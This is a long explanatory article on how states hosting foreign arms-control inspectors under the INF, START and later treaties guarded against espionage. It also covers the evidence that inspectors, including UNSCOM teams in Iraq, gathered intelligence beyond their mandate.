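# Hosting foreign arms inspectors: espionage fears, security measures and what they cost

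## Why would a state that invites inspectors treat them as possible spies?

In an on-site inspection, personnel from another party or an international body visit a place such as a missile base, factory or storage depot to check compliance with an arms agreement. Governments also monitor one another from a distance with satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, known in arms control as "national technical means". Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they cannot show what a factory is building inside. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore let each other's inspectors into missile plants and bases that had previously been closed to the other side. Each government was admitting agents of its main military rival, and had to assume that some of them would try to see more than the inspection required.

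The host is the state that receives the inspectors and any company that runs the site. Who counts as an inspector depends on the agreement. Under the inspection protocol of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, inspectors were citizens of the rival country. Their government listed their names, and the other government could object to any of them. Escorts are the host personnel who accompany inspectors throughout a visit. They interpret, answer questions and support the host's counterintelligence, which here means detecting and stopping intelligence gathering by members of inspection teams. When the first Soviet inspectors landed in California in July 1988, the American escort teams included security specialists, missile technicians and linguists, the Associated Press reported in *Soviet Experts Arrive in U.S. to Inspect Weapons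 Factories*.

Neither side claimed to be surprised by this. Shortly after the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* quoted an American official who assumed that each team would try to see things it should not. The new American inspection agency planned to recruit engineers and people with intelligence training. Specialists already used the term "collateral collection" for intelligence that inspectors gather on matters outside the treaty they are verifying.

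### Where the mandate ends

Inspectors can be allowed into buildings that had no part in making the weapons a treaty bans. At Air Force Plant 19 in San Diego, run by the weapons manufacturer General Dynamics, only a few buildings had made launchers for the ground-launched cruise missiles that the 1987 treaty banned. Yet a Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that every building there would be open to inspection. This made sense because anyone who wanted to keep making launchers in secret would be unlikely to use the buildings that the other side knew about.

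Once on site, the inspectors could enter a space only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile, a missile stage, a launcher or a listed piece of support equipment. They could only measure smaller spaces and view them from outside. A later report on the plant, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, described teams of ten Soviet inspectors who split into two or three groups and worked through the complex with tape measures and clipboards. An officer of the American inspection agency said they could view only objects within the treaty's defined dimensions.

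The complex covered 1.6 million square feet and also housed production lines for the company's space division and offices of several Defense Department agencies, none of which had anything to do with cruise missile launchers. An inspector could therefore stand lawfully in a building where nearly everything in view fell outside the treaty's mandate. Hosts worried that inspectors could learn something useful without breaking in anywhere, because the treaty brought them within sight of it.

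### Moscow's long refusal

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders cited this worry as grounds for refusing all inspectors. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own the world's fissile material and have unlimited rights to inspect every atomic facility. Soviet leaders rejected it. Two years later Jacob Malik, their representative at the United Nations, gave a reason that, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, guided Soviet policy for many years. He said it would be folly to disclose everything if other states could then find a pretext for abandoning disarmament once they had learned what they wanted to know.

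At Geneva in 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military information and allow flights over each other's territory. In the American record of what followed, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, Bohlen (1955) called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that the plan was little more than a way for both sides to acquire intelligence, and would leave their armaments unchanged or even let them grow.

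Khrushchev set out the full argument six years later to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser. The Soviet record, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), shows that he objected less to inspection itself than to inspection before disarmament. If monitoring came first, he said, it would be "nothing other than intelligence". The Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, might conclude that they were weaker than they had thought, and would then have a motive to abandon disarmament. He wanted the monitoring at each stage to cover only that stage, so that nobody could "poke his nose" into the next one. Once disarmament was complete, he said, inspectors could go anywhere at any time, because a country with no weapons and no army would have nothing left to spy on.

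Khrushchev's rule that a state should reveal only what it is giving up is sound in principle, but it prevents the inspecting side from checking what it most needs to know. Inspectors who watch a hundred missiles being cut up don't learn how many remain, and that number determines whether a country is complying with a treaty ceiling. American negotiators wanted to inspect the weapons a country kept, which Khrushchev's rule did not allow.

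It is harder to say how sincere the fear was. Khrushchev made these remarks to American officials, so they could have been a bargaining posture, though he held to the same line for years. He told another American envoy, Averell Harriman, that a promise to inspect only for nuclear tests reminded him of a cat that swore to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Shearer (1984), a US Air Force colonel, judged in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* that the fear of espionage was probably real. He traced it to an old Russian preoccupation with military secrecy and, more importantly, to the leadership's need to control information and limit contact with foreigners at home. Shearer was inferring these motives from the outside, but he also pointed to a practical reason for resisting inspection. Soviet officials could already follow American weapons programmes through congressional hearings, Pentagon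 reports and the trade press, so they would have learned little from inspections and given up a great deal of secrecy. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington also sometimes put forward inspection proposals to embarrass Moscow, which cannot have encouraged Moscow to accept them.

The two sides avoided the problem for a while. Once satellites could count launchers, President Johnson offered to place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, and the strategic arms talks that began in 1969 went ahead for a decade without any on-site inspection. The Soviet government accepted inspectors where there was little of military value to see, as in Antarctica under the 1959 treaty. In 1976 it went further and signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions that provided for American observers on Soviet soil, but the US Senate did not approve it for years.

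### What changed in 1987

Soviet policy on inspection changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986 the Soviet Union adopted the Stockholm Document with the United States and 33 other states. It let four-person teams of officers inspect large military exercises at short notice, and the host state had no right to refuse. The next month, at the Reykjavik summit, Soviet negotiators agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification of missile cuts, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) recounts. In Prague in April 1987 Gorbachev said that inspectors should be able to see the missiles and launchers left after the reductions, along with test ranges, factories and bases in third countries, access that Khrushchev had refused.

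It also made the Americans hosts, which seems to have surprised both delegations. In *San Diego Plant Apparently Included*, a November 1987 Los Angeles Times report, a senior US official said the Soviet side had thought the American demand for factory inspections was a bluff, and had expected Washington to drop it rather than let Soviet inspectors into American plants. Soviet negotiators were soon proposing forms of inspection that the United States would not accept.

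Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), a Defense Department body that inspected Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States. The treaty entered into force on 1 June. According to *A New Treaty, a New Agency*, a chapter of OSIA's official history republished by the Federation of American Scientists, all the Stockholm states together carried out only five challenge inspections in 1987, while the INF Treaty gave the two powers the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31.

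### The agreements

Most of the evidence on how hosts behaved comes from six inspection arrangements.

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in all. It allowed short-notice visits and also portal monitoring, in which resident inspectors continuously watched a plant's exits and fence but had no free access to its interior. Portal monitoring was allowed at one factory in each country, Votkinsk in Russia and the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah. Inspections ended in 2001 after 851 visits, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

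The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the two presidents in July 1991 and in force from 1994 to December 2009, cut each side's long-range forces to 6,000 accountable warheads. Its inspection protocol, well over a hundred pages long, provided for twelve types of on-site inspection. For hosts, the important difference from INF was that START inspectors examined weapons the host was going to keep and checked the number of warheads on missiles ready for use.

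New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles, and had simpler and cheaper inspections. In its first eleven months, American teams made 16 inspections in Russia and Russian teams made 17 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, so no nuclear arms treaty now gives the United States or Russia the right to send inspectors to the other's missile bases. When it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked, in the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. By October, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Moscow daily Kommersant, the two countries had no arms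 control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but the US government showed no interest and wants China included in any new agreement. On 19 October Donald Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament at a possible November meeting with Putin and Xi Jinping, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

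The Open Skies Treaty, which 27 nations concluded in 1992, revived the idea Eisenhower proposed in Geneva. Its members may fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, so the host has to guard against aerial cameras rather than inspectors inside its buildings.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons worldwide. Its inspectors answer to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and not to their own governments. By about 2004 they had carried out more than 1,300 inspections in over 50 countries. No member had yet requested a challenge inspection, which a state can demand when it suspects another of a breach.

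After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sent inspectors to verify this. Because Iraq did not negotiate the terms of its inspections, it is the main case of an unwilling host, and it had far less say than Moscow or Washington over what inspectors could see.

### Proof and secrets in the same room

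In each of these cases, the host needs to be open enough to prove its compliance without exposing secrets unrelated to the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, checking compliance takes a few specific facts, such as whether a missile is of a banned type, while an intelligence service wants to know how well the missile works and how the army would use it. In principle, a host could provide the first kind of information and withhold the second.

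The same object often holds both the evidence inspectors need and military secrets the treaty does not cover. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 missile, but it also made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that was similar and slightly larger. American inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside an SS-25, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Soviet hosts could prove this only by letting Americans examine canisters that held one of their most valuable weapons.

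Both governments decided that inspections were worth this risk, but neither was keen to discuss it in public. The Los Angeles Times attributed their silence partly to politics, because a loud argument about spying would have helped conservatives in both countries who opposed this treaty and future ones. Official statements from the period may therefore understate how serious officials privately thought the danger was.

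One cost of guarding secrets from inspectors is the money a host spends on escorts, security staff and site preparation, and loses in working time. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) that five arms accords then under negotiation or awaiting ratification would cost the United States a one-time sum of $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion, and $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year after that. Those totals include destroying surplus weapons and conducting American inspections abroad, so guarding secrets accounts for only part of them.

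Security measures can also weaken verification, because a limit that keeps inspectors away from a secret may keep them away from a violation too. At INF sites, for example, if the host declared that a launch canister held a type of missile the treaty did not cover, inspectors could measure the canister and use radiation detectors on it, but they could not look inside. Theorists have studied how much certainty a state should give up for secrecy, but governments have never settled the question for good. When the US Senate debated New START in 2010, some critics doubted that inspections would reveal enough to catch Russian cheating, while others complained that the same inspections would give Russia too much access to American nuclear forces.

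## What could an inspector learn that the treaty did not cover?

Inspectors who knew what to look for could legally collect most of what interested them by looking around and remembering what they saw. The United States staffed its new inspection agency partly from the Military Liaison Mission, a 14-man team that had watched Soviet forces in East Germany since the Second World War under an agreement between the two armies. The Los Angeles Times called the mission's work the closest precedent for treaty inspections and reported its nickname, "legalized spying". In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of the team's officers, Major Arthur Nicholson. Scott Ritter, a Marine lieutenant who worked on counterintelligence at the agency, recalled in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart* (2017) that several of Nicholson's colleagues joined the agency three years later. They included its director,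 Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who had commanded the mission when Nicholson was shot.

According to the Los Angeles Times, American inspectors at a Soviet base would note the quality of the engineers, the names of programme leaders, the types of radar and the antennae on parked bombers. They would also look for power lines too heavy for the base's ordinary needs. They could do all this without a hidden camera, and an analyst at home could then try to work out what an oversized line supplied.

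### Metal filings

A sample can reveal something that the visitor who takes it does not understand or even see. In December 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported a Soviet defector's claim that Soviet officials visiting American aircraft plants several years earlier had picked up metal filings from the factory floor on shoes with special adhesive soles. He said the filings had yielded valuable data on the alloys used in aircraft.

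Weiss, a former National Security Council official, tells a similar story in his 1996 article *Duping the Soviets*. In his version, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes during a visit to Boeing, sometime after exchanges of specialists began in 1972. Weiss gives no source. The two accounts may describe the same visit and may go back to the same person, so the second does little to confirm the first. Neither identifies the alloys or shows that a Soviet factory used them. Both concern guests on plant visits, years before any treaty inspector arrived.

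The method is still plausible, and an escort who watched only a visitor's eyes and hands would miss it. Soviet hosts seem to have worried about sampling too. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that before an international team visited the Soviet chemical depot at Shikhany, the hosts had painted the walls, repaved the roads and brushed over the ground in the areas on the tour. He said they did this to prevent sampling, though he was guessing at the motive.

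### Telephones and employees

Inspectors who lived near a plant for months had chances to spy that a visiting team lacked. American officials thought a Soviet engineer could buy equipment at a local electronics shop, modify it in his rooms and eavesdrop on the surrounding area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies*. The host's guards could not enter those rooms.

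An inspector who intercepted telephone calls might have learned a good deal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for Congress, quoted a Senate committee's warning that calls carried by microwave links or satellites, including those about weapons research and the defence industry, were extremely vulnerable to interception. Commercial calls could also be valuable. Weiss recounts that in 1972 the Soviet Union secretly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while listening to the grain dealers' telephone calls, which let it hear both sides of the market.

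The officials were describing a possibility when they spoke of the engineer and his equipment. It's also unclear how much a receiver in an apartment would have added to what Moscow already had. Alexander Maksimov, a Soviet general quoted in the same Office of Technology Assessment study, said in 1989 that Soviet satellites could intercept radio conversations and relay them almost immediately. A receiver on the ground could presumably pick up weaker local signals and stay within range of them all day.

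Resident inspectors could also get to know plant workers and might persuade one to pass on secrets. Earlier visits gave American officials grounds for suspicion. Weiss writes that about a third of a 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation in the 1970s were known or suspected intelligence officers. A group of senior managers from the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. The INF Treaty made such last-minute additions harder by fixing the list of sites in advance.

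In Truthdig, Ritter describes how American officials judged the risk that Soviet officers would recruit American inspectors, rather than the risk that inspectors would recruit people in the host country. The officials thought short visits by teams that stayed together gave Soviet officers little chance, but at Votkinsk Americans would live among Soviet citizens. Ritter drew up a plan for random lie-detector tests and three counterintelligence posts, and the secretary of defense approved it. Colonel Douglas Englund, who jointly ran the monitoring operation, called the plan lunacy. Lajoie settled the argument by agreeing to take one test himself and then quietly end the testing, while Englund kept the three posts and chose who filled them.

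In Utah the FBI handled counterintelligence against the resident Soviet inspectors. At the Hercules plant, every employee and senior manager received training on the treaty and security precautions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Adding satellite images

Much of what an inspector notices means little on its own. A fenced plant with a large open floor and a rail line might make missiles or something harmless. But once an inspector has pointed it out, analysts can aim satellites at it and look up old photographs of it, as the Los Angeles Times explained.

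Most weapons programmes have a "signature", a visible feature that gives them away. In the lead-up to the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts identified Soviet jets from the unusual crates used to ship them. One of them said that they never saw an actual MiG. An inspector who sees an unfamiliar crate or vehicle beside a known weapon gives analysts a new signature to look for at sites that no inspector has visited.

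Information also passes from satellites to inspectors. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, pointed out that a state cannot demand to inspect an undeclared site until satellites, electronic eavesdropping or another source has given it grounds for suspicion. A state could abuse this by asking to see a site that puzzled its intelligence analysts for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment said that satellites and inspections reinforce each other, but that it could not convey how much without citing secret examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the combination yielded.

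Hosts could do little to stop inspectors from learning things the treaty did not cover, because the same observations could also help verify compliance. American inspectors were supposed to watch for buildings where the Soviet Union might be hiding banned missiles, so they had a legitimate reason to study a rail line or a fence that had nothing to do with their inspection.

### What Moscow and Washington wanted

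The two governments were expected to look for different things. A senior Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that he expected Soviet inspectors to look for signs of secret weapons programmes rather than treaty violations, because Moscow could already check American compliance by following congressional hearings. The most valuable find would be stealth technology, which makes aircraft and missiles hard to detect by radar, and parts of it might by accident be at a site that inspectors visited. Other experts named fire-control radar, which guides weapons to their targets, and advanced computer data.

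They also mentioned industrial processes and efficient plant design, which were less glamorous but were areas where the Soviet Union was weak. Weiss describes a country that had excellent scientists but badly organised factories, and managers who struggled to turn laboratory results into products. An engineer can learn something about organising a factory by walking through a good one.

Washington mostly wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union made, and how it stored and moved them. The data exchanged under the treaty had just shown how poor American estimates were. American agencies had thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 30 launchers for its shorter-range missiles, but Moscow declared 82 operational launchers and 167 operational missiles, with 33 more in storage. Officials hoped that a missile engineer on an inspection team might see enough of a Soviet plant to help them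 build a better model of production.

They also disagreed about the larger SS-20. Moscow declared 650 of these missiles, and Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the figure. A press clipping filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) cites unnamed sources who described a fight over the figure inside the Pentagon. The sources said Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force, while one faction argued that the treaty would let Moscow keep a large hidden stock.

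At missile bases, American inspectors would try to learn how ready and reliable the missiles were. They also wanted to know about the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, which guarded nuclear warheads until it released them to the military. Analysts would learn something about how that custody worked from the number and position of the KGB's uniformed troops. Since the missiles at these bases were about to be destroyed under the treaty, such details mainly helped analysts understand the Soviet forces that would remain.

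Washington wanted to know how many SS-25s the Votkinsk plant produced, and it could learn this without spying, even though the treaty did not cover the missile. Its monitors had to check the SS-25s leaving the plant for hidden SS-20s, so they could also count them.

### Why officials worried most about Utah

The Soviet monitors at Magna, Utah, could not go inside the Hercules plant there, but American counterintelligence officials still considered it the site most exposed to intelligence gathering that the treaty did not permit, by technical means and through people. Seven of the eight Soviet nominees whom Washington rejected as suspected spies were meant to live at Magna, according to the Los Angeles Times.

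According to the Los Angeles Times' *Utah Town's Residents Are Ready for the Russians*, 30 to 40 Soviet citizens were expected to spend 13 years in the area.

One official also worried that Soviet intelligence would gain a base in a new region. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union had listening posts and agents on the East and West Coasts "but none in middle America", and that the United States wanted to keep it that way. An intelligence officer living near Magna could try to intercept calls from any defence firm or base within range, or to recruit people who had never worked for Hercules.

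The plant was also worth spying on. Hercules had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the inspection agency's official history. The Soviet monitors were watching for something the plant no longer made. The company's Magna operations employed 4,000 people and also made motors for the MX and the Trident 2, long-range missiles that the treaty did not cover. The monitored area covered 185 fenced acres, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Anyone who logged that traffic for years could learn something about the plant's output. The monitors could also examine any cargo larger than the Pershing II's first stage. A photograph in the official history shows them in anti-static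 suits, inspecting a rocket motor product that had left the plant.

However, the United States knew exactly who the Soviet residents were and where they lived. American officials arranged the construction of their permanent housing, about eight miles from Magna. They also inspected the prefabricated monitoring building that the Soviet side flew in, according to the Federation of American Scientists. About thirty known Soviet residents were probably easier to watch than the agents Moscow already had on the coasts. In return, the United States gained access to Votkinsk, which had been closed to foreigners until American inspectors moved there.

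### Who gained more

William Harris of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in the Los Angeles Times that the United States would do at least as well as the Soviet Union. He predicted that Soviet inspectors would gather more information but get no more use from it overall. Because American society was more open, the United States would get more value from the same amount of information. His reasoning resembles the idea of diminishing returns, since an inspector learns more from a first look inside a closed factory than from another detail about an industry that already publishes a lot.

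Other experts thought the field in which each side gained mattered more than the total. One of them, unnamed in the paper, said the United States had more to lose than to gain in technology. Most of the experts the paper consulted saw no obvious advantage for either side. All of them were guessing, since the treaty had just been signed and no inspections under it had taken place.

Harris's argument depends on how much Moscow could already learn without inspectors. The best evidence comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on Soviet technology theft. A French official who studied them concluded that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*. If so, a few inspectors would have added little to what Moscow could already learn.

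But Vetrov's papers also give the other side some support. Weiss reports that the KGB's technology branch had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements, and that the United States had lost technology in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. The Soviet Union clearly wanted Western technology and knew how to use it. Once NATO governments had the papers, they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers, and the network in Europe collapsed. By 1988 Moscow probably had fewer ways to obtain technology than ten years earlier, which would make access to an American plant more valuable. Weiss proposed the operation that fed doctored products to that network, so he had reason to emphasise both the threat and the success against it. Shearer had warned in 1984 that the open society's advantage "may not hold in all circumstances", partly because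 Soviet officials could not learn everything they wanted from published sources.

The INF Treaty mostly kept inspectors away from the technology that hosts feared losing. Soviet monitors stayed outside the plant at Magna, and the size rule kept visiting teams out of the smaller spaces in San Diego. The Soviet Union also had about 110 sites open to inspection, compared with 25 on the American side. For inspections this limited, Harris had the stronger argument.

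His case weakens as access widens, and American officials acted as though they knew this. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in a December 1987 speech, also in the CIA file, that only inspections "anytime, anywhere" with no right of refusal offered any hope of guaranteeing that Moscow had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the United States' interest. The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included Harris, listed the loss of sensitive information first among the major potential drawbacks of on-site inspection. It said that weighing the benefits against the costs and risks was especially important for inspections without limits.

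Some of what a rival learned may have helped the host, although both camps counted all of it as a loss. Shearer argued that governments which know little about an opponent's forces prepare for the worst case and build more weapons than the real threat requires. If so, the United States could benefit when Soviet inspectors saw that an American base held nothing alarming. This reasoning doesn't apply to stealth or fire-control radar, because a rival that knows how they work is better able to defeat them.

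## Is there evidence that inspectors did spy?

Accusations of spying by inspectors cover three kinds of conduct. Inspectors may look around lawfully and tell their government everything they noticed. A government may place intelligence officers on its inspection teams, or it may use an inspection as cover to collect intelligence unrelated to the agreement. There is published evidence of all three, but most of it comes from Iraq in the 1990s. The evidence on the INF and START inspections consists mainly of suspicions that officials voiced before any inspector arrived.

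### What inspectors told their governments

Inspectors break no rule by looking around, so spying of this kind seldom leaves a record. The clearest admission concerns the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to inspect Iraq's non-nuclear weapons programmes. In January 1999 a senior American official told reporters that the Americans on its teams had worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but that "afterwards, of course," they were debriefed, according to Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post.

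Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, objected to inspectors reporting to their own governments during a mission. He told Gellman that American team leaders had sent their findings straight to Washington during one controversial inspection in 1991, and that he had stopped it. He had far less control over what they said after they returned home.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty worked for their own governments and reported to them as part of the job, so nobody needed to admit to debriefings. Americans at Votkinsk lived in the town and walked the factory's perimeter twice a day. Ritter recalled in Truthdig that before the first trip Colonel Englund told him to "keep your eyes open, your mouth shut and your brain on". Englund wanted him to learn how portal monitoring worked, but an intelligence officer who followed that advice would also have noticed much more.

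### Suspected officers on the Soviet lists

In June 1988 the United States rejected eight of the people Moscow had proposed as INF inspectors. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times about the rejections and said the men had past links to Soviet intelligence, though not necessarily to operations against the United States. Each side had submitted three lists of 200 names, for short-term visitors, resident monitors and aircrews, and some names appeared on more than one list. The American lists named about 450 different people. If the Soviet lists overlapped as much, Washington rejected fewer than one nominee in fifty.

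Seven of the eight were meant to live at Magna. This may be because Moscow put its intelligence officers where they could stay longest, or because American agencies checked future residents more strictly than people who would visit for a few days.

The public has little basis for judging the suspicions. Washington did not have to give a reason for rejecting the seven, and a past in intelligence does not prove that a man was coming to Utah to spy. The case against the eighth was stronger, because the United States or one of its allies had already declared him unwelcome. One official gave a hypothetical example of how such a past might come to light. A nominee had done intelligence work at the Soviet embassy in Japan, and the Japanese had told Washington. Moscow is not known to have complained about the rejections, perhaps because the suspicions were right, or perhaps because it had hundreds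 of other nominees and did not want a quarrel.

The officials who spoke to the newspaper also argued more broadly that Soviet intelligence had not slackened under Gorbachev. They had some recent evidence. A month earlier, Canada had expelled or barred 17 Soviet officials, some of whom had allegedly tried to infiltrate a Montreal firm with access to secret radar and sonar technology.

Moscow rejected none of the Americans, though many had intelligence backgrounds. According to Ritter, the new agency drew on people who had held intelligence posts on submarines, reconnaissance aircraft and ground listening stations, or had worked at the embassy in Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who led the first American inspection team to fly into Moscow, had served in the Military Liaison Mission in East Germany. If Moscow had applied Washington's test, it could have rejected many of them. It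 may have decided that officers it knew about were a tolerable risk if they were escorted.

American agencies had long argued among themselves about the same choice, whether to admit a known agent. One source told the Los Angeles Times that the answer was no, "unless we want to let them in knowingly", in which case counterintelligence officers could try to compromise the agent or watch whom he dealt with. If the United States refused him, his government could send someone the FBI did not recognise. But if surveillance had failed at Magna, Moscow would have gained the listening post in the American interior that officials feared. The newspaper could not establish whether officials had spotted more than eight suspects, so some may have entered under watch.

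### Scanners in Baghdad

Many more intelligence officers worked on the Iraq inspections, and American officials eventually acknowledged it. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, as the United Nations (2000) noted when planning UNSCOM's successor. On 7 January 1999 the New York Times cited officials who said that American spies had worked undercover on the teams, which gave them "a protected presence inside Baghdad" (quoted in Solomon, *War and Forgetfulness*). The next day the Washington Post reported that several countries had assigned intelligence agents to the teams (reproduced in Klevnas, *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*). American officials insisted to the Post that none of the Americans had reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels.

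The article also describes an eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM itself approved. Its inspectors had concluded that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and that the security forces hiding them also protected Saddam Hussein. Those forces used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Ritter, by then an UNSCOM inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the plan in 1996.

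Inspectors recorded coded messages in Iraq and sent the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Some of the messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming or ordered staff to hide material. The decoding took too long for inspectors to act on these warnings, but it helped them understand how Iraq hid material.

UNSCOM soon had trouble getting its own results. In September 1996 Ekeus told John Deutch, the CIA director, in a memo that the commission had carried out three of these missions since January and had been "denied access to the data". Gellman (1999) reported this in the Post on 6 January.

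In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment. This picked out frequencies of interest to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, and sent it the signals by satellite. American officials said the change meant inspectors no longer risked being caught with scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain sole control of the intercepts. Washington now decided what UNSCOM saw, and gave the intercepts only to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and to his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that Washington arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw material.

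Officials conceded this in stages. On 6 January 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, Boston Globe, 1999) reported that American agencies had listened to the units responsible for Saddam's security and tracked his movements. The same day, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials described what they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' work. By 8 January they had confirmed the radio interception, but said the information Washington kept for itself had been of little value against the Iraqi government.

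They argued that nobody could have separated the two kinds of intelligence, since the same people guarded both the weapons and the president and used the same radio frequencies. That describes the radio traffic fairly, but it doesn't explain why the United States kept intelligence that UNSCOM had no use for. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman that UNSCOM had "directly facilitated" an American intelligence system in violation of its mandate. Some of them acknowledged that Annan was using the story to press Butler to resign. Butler denied the allegations. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" he said in a statement carried by RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

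### Antennas in the camera relays

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported an American operation that UNSCOM had not approved. The important differences, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, were that the Americans had hidden this operation from UNSCOM and had designed it to gather information unrelated to banned weapons.

UNSCOM had video cameras at more than 300 Iraqi arms installations and research sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside the stations and placed some of them near important points in Iraq's military communications.

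The antennas intercepted microwave links between Iraqi commanders and infantry and armoured units in the field. These links carry a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next and are hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites. American military planners valued the intercepts, but one UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

An American official said Washington wanted its own access to these communications rather than depending on a multinational body. Officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control but wrongly thought discovery unlikely. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected unexplained bursts of radio signals from the ground when American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and suggested to Tehran that the Americans were eavesdropping from UN headquarters.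 British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

Gellman relied on American government employees and documents that he did not publish, and Washington never confirmed the story. But its spokesmen also declined to repeat the flat denials they had given weeks earlier. White House spokesman David Leavy would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, and said that everything the United States did was to support it, CBS News reported in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

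Ekeus raised the most substantial objection. He thought the story could not be true because the relays stood in the open in Iraqi hands, and Iraqi counterintelligence, which was "dismantling these stations all the time", should have found any hidden antenna. Gellman's account partly answers this. The Americans who might have hidden the antennas also made repeated maintenance visits, and they told UNSCOM so little that its director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with their chief engineer until Washington recalled the colonel. Gellman's account is probably right in outline, although no one has publicly produced one of the antennas.

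### Ritter and Ekeus as witnesses

Ritter made the most sweeping claims about UNSCOM. When he resigned in August 1998, he accused Washington of undermining the inspections by cutting off intelligence. Officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, because of his marriage to a Russian and an inquiry into whether he had given Israel classified information. By February 1999 he was saying that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since as early as 1992, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. He also claimed in a then forthcoming book that nine CIA officers were on a team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. CBS News reported that the New York Times had noted he did not prove all his claims.

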